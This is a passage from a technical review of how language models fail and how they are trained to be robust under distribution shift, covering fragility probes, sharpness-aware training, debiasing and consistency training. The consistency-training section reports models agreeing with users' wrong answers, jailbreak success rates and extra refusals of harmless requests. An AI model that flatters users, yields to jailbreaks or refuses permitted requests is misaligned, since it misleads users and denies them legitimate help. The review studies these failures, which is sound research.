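The choice of which tokens to probe can matter much more after a distribution shift than on familiar data. On a smaller group of datasets, a probe trained on the average of all response tokens scored 0.58 on familiar data, and one trained on the last response token scored 0.57. When trained on a different task, they scored 0.25 and 0.09, and a probe trained on the last prompt token scored 0.07. The AIMO probe baseline also uses the last prompt token, so its 58% may understate what a better-designed probe could do.

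Srey and colleagues compared 19 features and also found that the best ones on familiar data were often not the best after a shift. One feature, the lookback ratio, compares the model's attention to the prompt with its attention to the text it has written. With Qwen-3-8B, the lookback ratio had an AUC of 0.82 on new datasets of the same kind but only 0.55 on a different kind of task. Internal variance, which combines the disagreement between layers with the entropy of the output, had AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75 on the same two tests. A probe trained on a few summary numbers may be less able to learn the peculiarities of one dataset than a probe trained on thousands of raw activations. However, the ranking of individual features changed substantially with Gemma-3-12B, so a developer can't assume that internal variance is the best choice for another model.

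Srey and colleagues recommend linear probes, but Stacey and colleagues find that they can be substantially less robust. The training method explains most of this apparent disagreement. In Stacey and colleagues' study, a linear probe trained step by step with gradient descent scored 0.26 after a change of task, about the same as a small neural network (0.25), while one fitted in a single calculation scored 0.05. Srey and colleagues trained theirs step by step and stopped when performance on validation data no longer improved.

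#### Long answers

The near-zero scores for long answers are partly a labelling problem. AlignScore, the automatic measure used in the table, checks whether an answer is factually consistent with a reference. When a language model judged the answers instead, the middle-layer probe scored 0.33 on familiar long answers and between 0.08 and 0.14 after a shift, which is a large but not complete fall. A probe trained on the language model's judgements scored −0.08 when tested against AlignScore on the same dataset, which suggests that the two measures differ on which long answers are good.

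Judging each claim separately makes the labels clearer, but probes still perform worse under distribution shift. Srey and colleagues had Qwen-3-8B write about people, books, cities and other subjects, then split the texts into individual claims. A probe trained on 256 claims from biographies had an AUC of 0.78 on similar biographies and averaged 0.62 on eight other sets. The entropy of the model's output, which needs no training, averaged 0.68. Olympiad solutions are also long, but a program can check their final answers, so poor labels should be less of an obstacle. Neither study tested long reasoning of this kind under shift, and both predicted correctness rather than fragility.

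The AIMO challenge will test only part of the objection. Its hidden problems are new, but the public validation data covers every type of model in the hidden test, so a winning detector might still fail on a model it hasn't seen. Holding out one model and one type of shift until the end would give a better estimate of how the detector would perform in use.

### Mechanism or difficulty

A small distraction may be more likely to cause an error on a hard problem that a model only just manages to solve than on an easy one, even when the model reasons in the intended way. A detector could then predict fragility from signs of difficulty, such as long working or hesitant wording. Suppose half the problems are hard for a model and 69% of its correct answers to them are fragile, compared with 31% for the other half. A detector that could only tell hard problems from the rest would be right 69% of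 the time, as often as the AIMO confidence baseline.

The simplest control is to predict fragility from difficulty alone. Experimenters could estimate difficulty from how often the model solves the original problem in repeated attempts, how long its working is, and how often other models succeed. A detector based on activations has to make predictions more accurate than they are with these measures alone.

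A stricter test compares two models that both solve the same problem on all ten attempts, where only one also solves the variants. The problem's difficulty is then little help in predicting which model is fragile. Each model should be the fragile one equally often across the test, or a detector could succeed by learning which model is generally weaker. The AIMO data already includes several models' results on every problem, so the organisers could report accuracy on such pairs of models alongside the overall score.

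*Internal Causal Mechanisms* includes a partial control of this kind. It uses the same inputs to train one probe on the part of the activations that stores the variable driving the answer and another on a part that stores background information. When the sentences about who receives an object were in another language, the first probe had an AUC of 0.81 and the second 0.54. Difficulty alone cannot easily explain this gap, since both probes saw the same inputs, although the first probe's activations may contain clearer signs of difficulty. When the multiple-choice exams included a distractor, the AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.69 and 0.70.

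Interventions can provide a stronger test of whether a detector has found the mechanism that fails. If it has, copying the relevant activations from the original problem into the run on a variant should repair the answer, while copying an equal number of unrelated activations should not. Zhu and colleagues used a similar method to recover part of the accuracy lost to typing errors, but did not connect the repair to a prediction made beforehand.

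Experimenters can also create the weakness deliberately by training two copies of a model, one on data where a cue reveals the answer and one on data where it doesn't. They could then select problems that both copies solve equally reliably while the cue is present, and test whether a detector trained on other cues can identify the copy that fails when the cue is removed. Because only that copy depends on the cue, the detector could not succeed just by recognising hard problems.

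## Adding generalisation estimates to the training objective

A developer who can predict that a model will fail on unfamiliar data still has to improve the model. Štefánik's second research question was whether training could do this directly, by minimising a generalisation estimate along with the ordinary loss:

*training objective = task loss + λ · generalisation estimate*

The number *λ* sets how much task loss the developer will accept in exchange for a better estimate. Suppose model A has a task loss of 0.20 and a sharpness of 0.50, and model B has a task loss of 0.25 and a sharpness of 0.10. Model A has the lower total when *λ* = 0.1 (0.25 against 0.26), but model B has the lower total when *λ* = 1 (0.35 against 0.70).

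Researchers have tested adding sharpness to the training objective of language models as an estimate of generalisation. Other methods change the task loss itself to discourage a model from relying on a known shortcut or neglecting a group of examples. Several studies report gains of a point or two on standard tests, but results on shifted data are fewer and much less consistent.

### Optimising a proxy

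An estimate that predicts accuracy across a set of finished models may stop predicting it once training starts to minimise the estimate. Training makes whichever changes lower the total loss most easily, and these may be unrelated to generalisation. For example, the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues described would lower a penalty on ordinary sharpness without changing any of the model's answers. If the estimate correlates with accuracy because both depend on something else, such as the learning rate, lowering the estimate by other means might also fail to improve accuracy.

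The opposite mistake is to discard a measure because it correlates weakly with accuracy. Penalising a measure might raise any model's accuracy by one point, but the measure would still correlate weakly with accuracy across models whose accuracies differ by ten points for other reasons. The correlation would also be weak if all the models had nearly the same value of the measure. Štefánik was therefore right not to rule out weakly correlated measures as penalties, but this argument gives no reason to expect any particular one to work. The direct test is to train the same model with and without the penalty, keeping everything else the same.

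### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds sharpness to the task loss. Because sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a distance *ρ* of the current weights, the sum is simply the highest loss within that distance:

*L(w) + sharpness = max L(w + ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ*

Finding this maximum exactly would take too long, so SAM approximates it at every training step:

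1. Compute the gradient *g* of the loss at the current weights *w*. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
2. Move uphill by a distance *ρ*, to *w + ρg/‖g‖*.
3. Compute a second gradient at this point.
4. Return to the original weights and move them downhill along the second gradient.

The earlier loss *½(100u² + v²)* is steep along *u* and shallow along *v*. At *u* = 0.01 and *v* = 1, the gradient is (1, 1), so ordinary training would change both weights equally. With *ρ* = 0.1, SAM first moves to about (0.08, 1.07), where the gradient is about (8.1, 1.1). Its update is therefore about eight times as large as ordinary training's along *u* and nearly the same along *v*. The larger steps along *u* make it hard for training to settle in a narrow valley.

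The second gradient costs about as much as the first, so SAM roughly doubles training time.

#### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) is popular because it takes little compute, so a method that doubles the compute is unattractive. Deng and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-2 Medium took 4.3 hours with LoRA, 4.8 with EFlat-LoRA and 9.1 with a version of EFlat-LoRA that computes both gradients. EFlat-LoRA saves time by using a running average of earlier uphill moves instead of computing a new one.

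*Bi-LoRA* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) adds a second low-rank correction to the model. At each step, one gradient is used to update the main correction to reduce the loss and the second to increase it, with a cap on the second's size. After training, the developer discards the second correction. On Llama 3.1-8B, a step took 109% as long as with ordinary LoRA, compared with 215% for LoRA with SAM.

The separate correction is also meant to fix a weakness in applying SAM to LoRA. Perturbing the two LoRA matrices can produce only the weight changes that those matrices allow. Liu and colleagues found that the resulting model's loss was flat within this restricted space but still rose sharply when they perturbed all the weights.

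The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for Llama 2-7B and average scores on four other tests for the two newer models. The random-noise method perturbs the full weights in random directions instead of searching for a harmful one.

| Method | Gradients per step | Llama 2-7B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1-8B, average | Qwen 2.5-14B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 1 | 58.2 | 49.8 | 64.8 |
| LoRA with SAM | 2 | 59.2 | 50.6 | 65.6 |
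| LoRA with random noise | 1 | 59.4 | 50.3 | 65.6 |
| Bi-LoRA | 1 | 60.3 | 51.2 | 66.6 |

Bi-LoRA is consistently the best of these four, beating LoRA by one to two points. Extra capacity does not seem to be the reason, since the Llama 3.1-8B average rose by only 0.07 when Liu and colleagues trained both corrections to minimise the loss. However, random noise does about as well as SAM with half the compute, so much of SAM's benefit may come simply from perturbing the weights.

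The scores are averages of three training runs, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points on GSM8K for LoRA, SAM and Bi-LoRA. These errors measure variation between runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. With GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, that uncertainty is about 1.3 points for any single score near 60%. Comparing methods on the same problems removes part of it.

Neither study shows that flatness protects against distribution shift. Deng and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-large model on only a few examples, and it averaged 82.3 with EFlat-LoRA and 80.0 with LoRA. They describe these results as generalisation under distribution shift, but they used each task's ordinary tests and took the LoRA score from an earlier paper. Liu and colleagues trained and tested on different datasets, which created some natural shift, but they did not reword problems or reverse a shortcut.

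#### Reinforcement learning

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) uses SAM in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when an automatic checker accepts its answer. RLVR often makes the model favour a few solutions it already found likely and neglect rarer correct ones, so the original model can solve more problems than the trained one if both get enough attempts.

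Flat-RLVR replaces an ordinary update with a SAM update at regular intervals. It uses the same sampled answers for both gradients, so it doesn't need to generate new ones. Kim and colleagues report that the trained model solves more mathematics problems at least once in 256 attempts, without losing accuracy on a single attempt. They also prove that Flat-RLVR increases the preference for common correct solutions over rare ones no more than ordinary training does, but the proof assumes that the effect of flatness outweighs the approximation error over the course of training.

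More varied solutions could make a model more robust if rewording a problem blocks only some of them. Researchers could test this by comparing the two training methods on original and reworded problems, with the same number of attempts.

#### Flatness as a cause

*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) tested whether lowering sharpness is enough to make a network generalise. The experiments use grokking, in which a network learns its training examples, stays near chance on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly learns the general rule. Harwani trained small transformers on addition with a fixed modulus (as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2), using 30% of all pairs of numbers. The networks were trained with SAM, with weight decay (which keeps pulling the weights towards zero), with both, or with neither.

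SAM alone produced by far the flattest networks, but none of its 180 runs generalised. Of the 200 runs that used weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalised, even though their solutions were much sharper. This is strong evidence that flatness is not sufficient for generalisation in this setting.

In a small theoretical example from Harwani, each input consists of ten numbers, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. One network memorises 100 training examples with a separate unit for each. Another has four units, one for each combination of the first two numbers, and is right on every possible input. Both networks can have a total curvature of 12, so a penalty on curvature cannot distinguish them. But the sum of squared weights is 9,200 for the memorising network and 16 for the general one, so weight decay favours the general rule.

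Weight decay penalises the norm of the weights, which is itself a generalisation measure. In these experiments, one measure worked as a training objective and another did not.

Adding SAM to weight decay made networks generalise up to about four times sooner, measured in passes through the training data. Since SAM needs two gradients per step, it cuts computation by at most about half. Harwani attributes the speed-up to stability. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training can settle where the curvature is below 20. In the paper's approximation, a moderate SAM perturbation can lower this limit to 10. Ordinary training could then settle at a memorising solution with a curvature of 15, but training with SAM could not.

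These networks have fewer than half a million weights, and the new examples come from the same addition table as the training examples. Harwani also found faster generalisation on language tasks, but did not test whether flatness alone is enough on those tasks. One of them also had a low threshold for generalisation, since a film-review classifier counted as having generalised at 54% accuracy, when guessing would give about 50%.

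### Worst-group training and invariance penalties

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, minimises the model's loss on the group where it does worst. During training, it tracks the average loss in each group and gives more weight to groups with a high loss.

Suppose word overlap gives the right answer for 90% of training pairs. A model that relies on it has a loss of 0.1 on these pairs and 2.0 on the rest, for an average of 0.29. A second model has a loss of 0.35 on both groups. Ordinary training selects the first model because its average loss is lower, but group DRO selects the second because its highest group loss is 0.35 rather than 2.0.

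To use group DRO, a developer must know the shortcut and label every training example by group. A program can do the labelling for word overlap, but not for a shortcut that nobody has identified. Group DRO can also fail on rare groups. If a model memorises the few examples in a group, its training loss on them falls to almost zero and the group loses its extra weight, even though the model still fails on new examples of the same kind.

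Invariance penalties require training data from several sources, or environments, instead of group labels. V-REx is the simplest to write down:

*objective = average loss + λ · variance of the loss across environments*

If a model has losses of 0.1 and 0.5 in two environments, the average is 0.3 and the variance is 0.04. With *λ* set to 10, the total is 0.3 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.7. A model with a loss of 0.35 in both environments has a lower total, 0.35, despite its higher average loss. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises a model if adjusting its final classifier separately for each environment would improve its performance. Fishr penalises differences between environments in how much the gradients vary within each one.

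All three penalties depend on environments in which the shortcut works to different degrees. If word overlap predicts the correct label for 90% of pairs in every source, a model that relies on it has the same loss everywhere and V-REx adds no penalty. Question-answering datasets often share shortcuts, so combining several of them may not provide the variation these methods need. V-REx is also an imperfect proxy for generalisation, because a model can lower the variance in its losses by getting worse in its best environment.

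Researchers disagree about whether a model should represent the source of a text. Štefánik planned to train models to identify the source, but he also cites Yi and colleagues (2021), who train a model so that the source can't be identified from its final layer. The two objectives have opposite effects on the same representations, so comparing them on one set of models would be informative.

### Training against a known shortcut

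In the product-of-experts method, a developer first trains a weak model that can use only a shortcut, such as word overlap, and then trains the main model together with it. For each possible answer, the method multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the products to add up to 1.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The main model gives the right one a probability of 0.6, and the shortcut model gives it 0.9:

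*combined probability = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93*

The learning signal, which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards the right answer, is 1 minus the probability assigned to that answer. The signal would be 0.40 for the main model alone, but it is only 0.07 in the product. The main model learns little from this example because the shortcut already predicts the answer.

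If the shortcut is misleading and gives the right answer a probability of only 0.1, the combined probability is 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.14. The signal rises to 0.86, so the main model learns most from examples where the shortcut fails. After training, the developer discards the shortcut model and uses the main model.

The method also weakens learning from examples where the shortcut and the text's meaning both support the right answer. LearnedMixin, a later version, is designed to limit this by learning how much to rely on the shortcut model for each example.

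A simpler approach is to reduce the weight of examples that a biased model finds easy:

*weight = 1 − biased model's probability for the right answer*

Suppose the biased model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 for the 90% of pairs where overlap works and 0.1 for the rest. Both groups then have a total weight of 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9), so overlap no longer predicts the answer in the weighted data. JTT ("just train twice") needs no prior knowledge of the shortcut. It first trains an ordinary model, then gives more weight to the examples that model gets wrong. These may include mislabelled or difficult examples as well as those where a shortcut fails.

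Confidence regularisation trains on every example but lowers the target confidence on the easy ones. An ordinary model, the teacher, first assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The more confident the biased model is, the more the method flattens these probabilities. If the teacher assigns 95% probability to one of two answers and the biased model assigns it 90%, the new model's target for that answer is about 57%.

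#### Results in question answering

In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) compared LearnedMixin and confidence regularisation with simple resampling, which repeats examples from the smaller group until both groups are equally common. They trained BERT-Base on SQuAD and targeted one shortcut at a time, such as answer length or the distance between an answer and words from the question. They measured both accuracy on unfamiliar datasets and shortcut reliance, expressed here as a gap in percentage points.

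The table gives the average change in F1, a score for the overlap between predicted and correct answers, across six targeted shortcuts.

| Method | AdversarialQA | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| LearnedMixin | −0.2 | −13.9 | −1.9 | −5.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | −0.2 | +5.9 | +1.3 | +2.3 |

Only confidence regularisation improved the overall average, and most of its gain came from NaturalQuestions. In the later ranking study by Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, scores on that dataset were almost unrelated to shortcut use. AdversarialQA scores tracked shortcut use well, but none of the methods improved those scores on average.

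The direct measurements are also evidence against shortcut removal as the explanation for the gains on unfamiliar datasets. When confidence regularisation targeted the distance between question words and the answer, average F1 on those datasets rose by 2.8 points, but reliance on that shortcut also rose, by 1.1 points. Only resampling consistently reduced reliance on the shortcut it targeted. LearnedMixin reduced shortcut use most on average, but it often lowered accuracy on SQuAD itself.

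Less certain targets may help a model for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Shuffling the biased model's confidence scores among the training examples could test this. If softening the targets this way improved NaturalQuestions scores just as much, the gain would not depend on identifying the shortcut.

Removing one shortcut can also strengthen others. Mikula and colleagues found that, for all three methods, reliance on the other shortcuts rose on average in the cases where the method worked best on its target. Štefánik's earlier survey cites several studies with similar findings. It also cites Wu and colleagues (2020), who improved generalisation by addressing several shortcuts together, though only in a single domain.

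Both specialised methods are slow to train and hard to tune. LearnedMixin took about 3.5 times as long to converge as ordinary fine-tuning, and confidence regularisation took about 4 times as long. Mikula and colleagues tuned both methods on the word-distance shortcut, where both then had their best average results on unfamiliar data. One LearnedMixin setting worked best at 0.4, although the method's inventors recommend 2.0. A larger base model may be a better use of the computation, since moving from RoBERTa-Base to RoBERTa-Large lowered shortcut use by 1.2 points on average without special training.

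### Identifying shortcut examples from their gradients

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, propose Shortcut-Aware Reasoning Training (SART), which needs no group labels or shortcut model. It does need a small validation set in which the shortcut does not determine the answer. SART computes two numbers for each training example:

- Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the example's gradient and the average gradient on the validation set. A negative value means that learning from the example would make the model worse on the validation set.
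- Answer concentration is the share of the gradient's size that comes from the final answer instead of the written reasoning.

Low alignment and high concentration both raise an example's shortcut score:

*score = max(0, 0.3 − alignment) + max(0, concentration − 0.5)*

*weight = e^(−3 × score)*

An example with an alignment of −0.1 and a concentration of 0.7 has a score of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and a weight of about 0.17. If its alignment and concentration are both 0.4, the score is 0 and it keeps its full weight.

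SART then changes the gradients themselves. If concentration is high, it halves the part of the gradient that comes from the answer. If alignment is below 0.3, it removes the component along the validation gradient. This rule makes sense only when alignment is negative. Suppose the validation gradient is (1, 0). SART turns a training gradient of (−1, 4) into (0, 4), which removes the harmful part. But it also turns (1, 4), whose alignment is 0.24, into (0, 4), which removes the part that would have helped on the validation set.

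#### The experiments

Cao and colleagues trained a transformer with 3.2 million weights on three artificial tasks, each with 2,000 training examples. In one, the task is to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first is at least 5. Of the training examples, 70% follow the shortcut and 30% follow the true rule. All validation and test examples follow the true rule. The table shows averages across the three tasks and includes eight of the eleven baselines.

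| Method | Accuracy on clean examples | Accuracy where the shortcut misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| JTT | 67.9% | 19.0% |
| Fishr | 68.1% | 16.7% |
| IRM | 73.3% | 34.4% |
| V-REx | 72.1% | 34.9% |
| Group DRO | 73.5% | 36.0% |
| Removing examples judged harmful | 76.0% | 47.7% |
| Removing high-confidence examples | 74.7% | 54.6% |
| SART | 92.5% | 87.9% |

SART beats the best baseline by 33 points when the shortcut is misleading. Reweighting alone reached 40.1% and changing the gradients alone reached 40.5%, so the reported gain depends on combining the two.

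The comparison has several problems. The description suggests that the shortcut rule determines the labels of 70% of the examples. If so, most training labels are wrong wherever the two rules disagree, and SART is using clean validation data to detect mislabelled examples. This is easier to justify, but it is a different problem from learning a shortcut in correctly labelled data. An obvious baseline would be to train directly on the 500 validation examples. These examples also follow the same rule as the test set, so the experiment does not show how well SART works under a shift that the validation set does not represent.

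Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. Cao and colleagues chose SART's settings from 80 combinations. The chosen settings score 87.6% and 74.2% in their report of that search, but 92.5% and 87.9% in the main results. They also describe the clean examples as ones where the shortcut gives the right answer. In the addition task, however, the ordinary model scores only 77.6% on the clean examples and 3.2% on those where the shortcut misleads. A model that followed the shortcut closely enough to score 3.2% on the misleading examples should score nearly 100% on the clean ones.

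SART takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary training. Computing a separate gradient for every example would be a much larger burden for a model with billions of weights. The experiments also provide no evidence that the two signals identify shortcuts in natural text.

### A decisive comparison

A fair test would give every method the same computing time, including tuning and training any extra model. If SAM computes two gradients per step, ordinary training should get twice as many steps. Each method would also get the same number of attempts to find good settings, because a carefully tuned new method will often beat a baseline with default settings.

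The final test must use distribution shifts that were not used in tuning. In a sentence-pair task, for example, developers could tune on ordinary validation data and on pairs where word overlap is misleading, then test on misleading negations, a new genre and paraphrases. A method that improved results only on the word-overlap pairs would have fixed a known weakness without making the model more robust in general.

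A university group could compare six methods: ordinary fine-tuning with weight decay, random weight noise, SAM, resampling, product of experts and confidence regularisation. With three model families and 20 settings per method, tuning would take 360 runs. Repeating the best setting five times for each method and family would add 90. At the end of each run, the researchers would measure accuracy, sharpness and shortcut reliance. If random noise improved robustness as much as SAM did, SAM's search for a harmful direction would be unnecessary. If a debiasing method improved accuracy without reducing shortcut reliance, something else would have to explain the improvement.

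Existing studies cover parts of this comparison:

| Study | Computation | Tuning and baselines | Shift | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Time per step measured | Same training protocol for all methods | No controlled shift | Llama and Qwen, 7 to 14 billion weights |
| Deng and colleagues | Total time measured | Several baseline scores copied from earlier papers | No controlled shift | RoBERTa, GPT-2 and two vision-language models |
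| Mikula and colleagues | Slower convergence reported but not equalised | Settings chosen on one shortcut | Three unfamiliar datasets and direct shortcut measurements | BERT-Base for the debiasing tests |
| Cao and colleagues | About 2.5 times ordinary training | 80 combinations for SART | Validation and test follow the same rule | One transformer with 3.2 million weights |
| Harwani | Counted in passes through the data | Weight decay, SAM, both and neither | New examples from the same source | Mostly very small networks |

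Liu and colleagues could extend their study with the least work, since they already have efficient training code and results for two model families. They could test the fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on GSM8K problems altered with new numbers, paraphrases and irrelevant clauses. Comparing how much accuracy is lost with LoRA, random noise, SAM and Bi-LoRA would show whether any of the one- to two-point gains on standard tests carry over to the altered problems.

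## Changing training data, rewards and the way answers are computed

Sharpness penalties and reweighting change the training loss. A developer can instead keep the ordinary loss and use different training examples or rewards, or leave the weights alone and have the model compute its answers differently. Several of these approaches greatly improve results on the change they target, but the gains often fail to carry over to other changes. One popular method makes models ignore correct hints as well as wrong ones.

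### Varied prompts and counterfactual pairs

A shortcut helps a model only while it works on the training data, so the most direct remedy is to add examples where it fails. MNLI would need 1,897 more examples that contradict the word-overlap rule to bring the rule's accuracy down to 50%. In a counterfactual pair, a small edit changes the right answer, as in the earlier example of the judge and the actor. Other variants change the wording but keep the answer, or change the numbers and recalculate the answer.

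Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested variants with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,981 moves, with prompts that listed the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". At test time, they renamed the commands and explained the new names in the prompt. In a second training set, every example used four random words as commands. They also prepared versions with worked reasoning before each move.

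| Training data | Familiar commands | Commands renamed 1 to 4 | Commands renamed with mixed symbols | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Moves, varied commands | 91% | 89% | 84% | 9% |
| Worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 22% | 28% |
| Worked reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 98% | 100% | 40% |

The model in the first row could still play. It succeeded 93% of the time when the researchers showed it the new command names but scored its answers by the old ones. The list of commands had never changed in training, so the model had learned to ignore it.

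Varying the commands fixed this failure but did not help with harder puzzles, for which the model needed worked reasoning. The names in the tests were new, but renaming was part of the training, so a developer has to know in advance which feature will change. The scores are probably a little high, because Lin and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on these same tests.

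### Learning from context and from fine-tuning

Sometimes a model can use information from its training data in only one direction. A model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" may fail to answer "Who is A's son?", although it answers easily when the sentence is in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared these two ways of learning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or put the same dataset in its prompt. For the largest datasets, the prompt included only an eighth of the documents. The datasets used invented names and words so that the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining.

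| Dataset | Training material | What the test asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | 3,600 examples linking names and descriptions | The name that fits a description, when training gave the name first |
| Comparisons | 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each in 10 examples | The same comparison in reverse |
| Syllogisms | 69 examples such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | The conclusion |
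| Hierarchy of categories | 2,200 short documents about 110 kinds of animals and objects, with nonsense words for the real ones | Rephrased facts, reversals, syllogisms, and inferences about categories with only one known fact |

On the celebrities, the model was nearly perfect when the data was in its prompt but had almost zero accuracy after fine-tuning. Guessing among the four names would give 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse than chance because it always chose names that had come at the end of a training example, regardless of the description.

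Putting the material in the prompt also worked better than fine-tuning on the other datasets, but by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning alone beat chance on reversals in the hierarchy, perhaps because related facts supported the reversed statement. On some of the hierarchy tests, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the material in its prompt than after fine-tuning. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the larger model's accuracy with the material in its prompt fell considerably, so the benefit also depends on how well a model can handle that material.

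Lampinen and colleagues address this by having the model make inferences in context and adding them to the fine-tuning data. With one prompt, the model rephrases and reverses each sentence, so "trillips are taller than zax" also yields "zax are shorter than trillips". With another, it is given the whole training set and infers what follows from one document in light of the rest. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data worked about as well as putting the training data in context on the celebrity test, and better on many of the other tests.

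The first prompt asks for reversals, so many of the reversed facts are in the training data before the test, and the result doesn't show that fine-tuning itself generalises better. The method can still be useful, but it only covers inferences that the model makes beforehand, and any false ones would also enter the training data. Inferences about categories with a single known fact remained difficult. The method therefore helps with questions that require using known facts in a new direction, but does little when the facts are missing.

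There is less evidence for skills than for facts. In an exploratory experiment, the model learned from eight examples an invented procedure for transforming formulas. Adding notes on the type of formula improved the results when a program wrote them, but not when a language model did.

### Consistency training

Consistency training needs no labels, because the model's own answer to a plain prompt serves as the target for an altered one. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, the loss is:

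*loss = −log p(y | altered prompt)*

Here *y* is the model's answer to the plain prompt from before this training began. The altered prompt might add that the user likes answer A. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) proposed a second version, activation consistency training (ACT), which minimises the squared distance between the model's activations on the two prompts, comparing only the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

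Both versions made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to agree with a user's wrong answer, without reducing its accuracy on ordinary exam questions. On one test set, BCT also cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request as, say, a role-playing game) from 67.8% to 2.9%.

It also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. Across two test sets, the model answered an average of 75.5% of such requests after BCT and 88.3% after ACT, but 38% of jailbreaks succeeded after ACT, against 6% after BCT. The two harmless sets contain only 191 requests in total, so the confidence intervals for 75.5% and 88.3% overlap slightly. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding ordinary examples of harmless requests would reduce the refusals.

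If the plain answer is wrong, the objective trains the model to repeat it, so Irpan and colleagues used only jailbreak examples where the plain answer was safe. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) applied the method to models that already agreed with users too readily. The training made them agree even more, according to *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026).

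The objective also doesn't train the model to respond to changes that matter. Suppose Mia buys three boxes of ten pencils and gives away five, which leaves 25. Adding that five pencils are shorter than the rest doesn't change the answer, but adding that she loses two more changes it to 23. Training only on additions like the first rewards a model for ignoring both.

#### Right and wrong hints

Gupta and colleagues measured this side effect in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared BCT, ACT, rate matching and a method that matches attention patterns. Rate matching, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to make a model choose the suggested answer about as often with the hint as without it.

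All four methods reduced how often both models followed wrong hints of the kind used in training. To test whether the methods were selective, the researchers measured how often a wrong hint changed an answer the model got right on its own, and how often a right hint corrected an answer it got wrong on its own. A selective method should reduce the second rate at most half as much as the first. In seven of the eight combinations of model and method, the second rate fell 1.10 to 1.36 times as much as the first. In the eighth, BCT on Llama, wrong hints kept most of their influence and right hints lost much more of theirs.

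Some loss is hard to avoid because a hint such as "I believe the answer is B" contains no evidence, so a model that doesn't know the answer has no obvious way to tell whether the hint is right. The model could still learn to reconsider the suggested option, or to resist hints only when it is confident in its own answer, but none of the methods clearly taught it to do either.

The improvement also depended on the hint's position in the prompt. In training, the hint always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt instead, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the errors from wrong hints. Training BCT with hints in four positions helped with hints at the end, but on Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the start.

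Correcting the targets with the true answers didn't make BCT selective either. However, both models are small and answered with a single letter and no reasoning, while Chua and colleagues designed BCT for written reasoning. Larger reasoning models might behave differently.

Rewarding right answers instead of agreement may work better. In an experiment cited by Gupta and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with hints that were right half the time, and their models continued to do well when the hint was right. For models that process images as well as text, *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) adds a bonus for consistency only if both answers are correct. A repeated mistake then earns nothing, but the method needs labels again.

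Consistency training is therefore suited to additions that never change the answer, but doesn't prepare a model for those that do. A useful next experiment would mix pairs whose answer stays the same with pairs whose answer changes, and report accuracy on each kind separately. Testing on altered puzzles such as those in *PHANTOM RECALL* would show whether consistency training makes models more likely to repeat a familiar solution.

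### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model imitates solutions written by someone else, while in RLVR, a form of reinforcement learning (RL), it learns from its own. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on tasks whose rules changed after training.

One task is a card game in which the model must combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task is street navigation, with compass directions in training and "left" or "right" in the test. The prompt always included the current rule. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B under the new rules. For navigation, this is the accuracy per step.

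| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The table is stronger evidence that this kind of fine-tuning does harm than that reinforcement learning generalises broadly, even though the paper's title became a slogan. In the card game, reinforcement learning gained only 3 to 3.5 points. The model also needed some supervised fine-tuning first to stabilise its answer format.

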